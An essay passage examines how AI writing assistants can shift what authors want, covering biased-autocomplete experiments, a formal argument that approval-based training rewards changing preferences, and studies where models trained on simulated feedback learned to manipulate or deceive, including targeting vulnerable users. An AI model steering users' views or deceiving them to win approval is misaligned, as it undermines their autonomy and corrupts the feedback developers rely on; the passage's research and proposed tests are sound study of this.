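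### Autocomplete that takes a side

CoTrace infers influence from the order and content of messages, so it can't establish what a person would have wanted without the model. An experiment can establish this by giving some people suggestions and others none. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes such an experiment, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people.

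In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided. As others typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words, which the researchers had instructed it to slant in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text, and it was larger than the effect of reading the list.

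In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions and then, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who got suggestions again moved toward the side the model's suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

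The researchers deliberately biased the model and measured opinions only in the short term. They also can't say why opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or the model's arguments may have come to mind more easily.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examine the writing process more closely. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just used a similar tool, and analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment on whether social media is good for society. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused, so people often began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own next point. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others wrote counterarguments, but the suggestions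 still determined what they wrote about.

In the sessions, the odds that an essay covered a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen a suggestion on it. For text the writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association could exist because the model based its suggestions on what people had already written. But the experiment randomly assigned people to a model that praised social media or one that criticised it, and the two groups wrote about noticeably different topics.

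The writers in Reza and colleagues' interviews insisted on being able to refuse suggestions. The people in this study could refuse them and felt fully in control, but they could not choose which ideas the model suggested.

### The case that steering can pay

These findings support a more general worry, that a system can score well by changing what an author wants. The argument runs as follows:

1. What an author wants depends partly on what the model shows her.
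2. Developers judge and train models by how well the output fits what she wants once she has seen it, for example by her ratings or by how little she edits.
3. Some wishes are easier for a model to satisfy than others.
4. A model can therefore raise its score by serving the wish she already has, or by moving her toward one that is easier to serve.
5. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

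If all this is right, a satisfied author is not proof that the model served her intent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the author wants a restrained ending. The model writes these only fairly well, so each such draft is worth 0.6 to her. An uplifting ending is worth 0.2 to her now, but if reading one changed her taste, later uplifting drafts would be worth 0.9, because the model writes them fluently. Over n drafts, the total scores are

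serving her taste: 0.6n

changing her taste: 0.2 + 0.9(n − 1)

Serving her taste scores higher over two drafts (1.2 against 1.1), but changing it scores higher over three (2.0 against 1.8). One draft would seldom change anyone's taste so completely. The model doesn't need to plan to change her taste, because training only has to favour whatever scored higher.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a general version for a system that can change a person's preferences once, irreversibly, and is scored at each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. If the average score available is higher after the change than before, changing the person becomes the best strategy once the interaction is long enough. Shortening the interaction doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait, for instance, raises the score immediately and loses the user's trust only later,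 so a system that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to use it.

The least certain step is whether training on authors' approval would produce this behaviour in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behaved well with everyone else.

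There is some evidence from real users that approval can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Neither study shows a writing assistant learning to change an author's taste, so the argument describes only a plausible incentive for one to do so.

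### Editors, second thoughts and records

One reply is that influencing an author's intent is not a fault in itself, since human editors do it too. An editor who tells an author that her essay is really about her uncle changes what she wants to write, and the author may be grateful. *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) makes the related point that a carpenter's plans change with the grain of the wood, and that this is part of the craft.

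Human influence may be easier to notice, though. In the CoTrace study, 14.8% of influential messages between human partners worked indirectly, compared with 25.3% in conversations with the chatbot. Participants also described human partners as pushing back and checking what they meant. These findings come from only five pairs planning trips, but they fit how an editor says "I would cut this" and gives a reason. An editor also has her own taste and works with a limited number of authors, while one model can influence a very large number in the same way. Sarkar cites an experiment with 293 participants in which even a single AI-generated idea made people's short stories more alike.

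Another reply is that the author can endorse a suggestion on reflection. If she thinks it over and still prefers the ending with the apron, it seems patronising to say that the preference isn't hers. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that deferring to an AI is harmful only if the person ends up acting against their own values. But the same influence may have produced the author's later approval. In an example from the paper on changing preferences, Alice asks an assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

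Holding the author to her original wishes would be no better, because the model would have to keep writing about her own lesson after she had realised the essay was about her uncle. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each risks either allowing unwanted influence or ruling out helpful influence. One of the strictest allows a change only if the person would prefer the result to having no assistant, whichever preferences she might come to hold. In several of the paper's examples, the only policy that passes this test is to do nothing.

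A third reply is that a record of where each requirement came from lets the author judge for herself. She could see that her wish for restraint followed the model's two endings, and ask for other endings before committing to restraint. The failed warnings are a reason to doubt this, although a warning that a tool is biased is less specific than a record of which suggestion preceded which request. The record also can't include endings the model never offered, and people can draw opposite conclusions from it. When two graduate students used CoTrace to review how two other students had used a chatbot for an assignment, one gave a student zero for relying on the chatbot and the other left the same student's mark at 100. Both had chosen those marks before they saw the analysis.

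### Telling help from steering

Help and steering both change what an author wants, so they must differ in what determines the direction of the change. Help depends on the author's material and purposes, so the same assistant should change different authors' wishes in different ways. Steering moves all authors toward whatever the model tends to produce or its training rewards. Researchers could look for steering by recording what authors want before they see any suggestions, then checking whether their wishes become more alike than those of authors working without the model.

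They could also vary the suggestions at random. If authors who see one pair of endings come to want restraint, and similar authors who see another pair come to want a moral, their stated preferences reflect the endings they were shown more than the authors themselves. The most useful follow-up would be to have each author compare her chosen ending with good alternatives from another source, some days later and away from the assistant. If she still preferred her ending, the model might still have influenced her, but her preference would not depend on a narrow choice or on the suggestion being fresh in her mind.

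In the meantime, tools can reduce the risk by how they present suggestions. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Ideas that could change the subject or the stance would appear less often and to one side, with alternatives. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Before asking for endings, the essay's author could likewise note what she wants a reader to feel in the last scene. She may well change her mind when she reads the endings, but she could compare them with her note.
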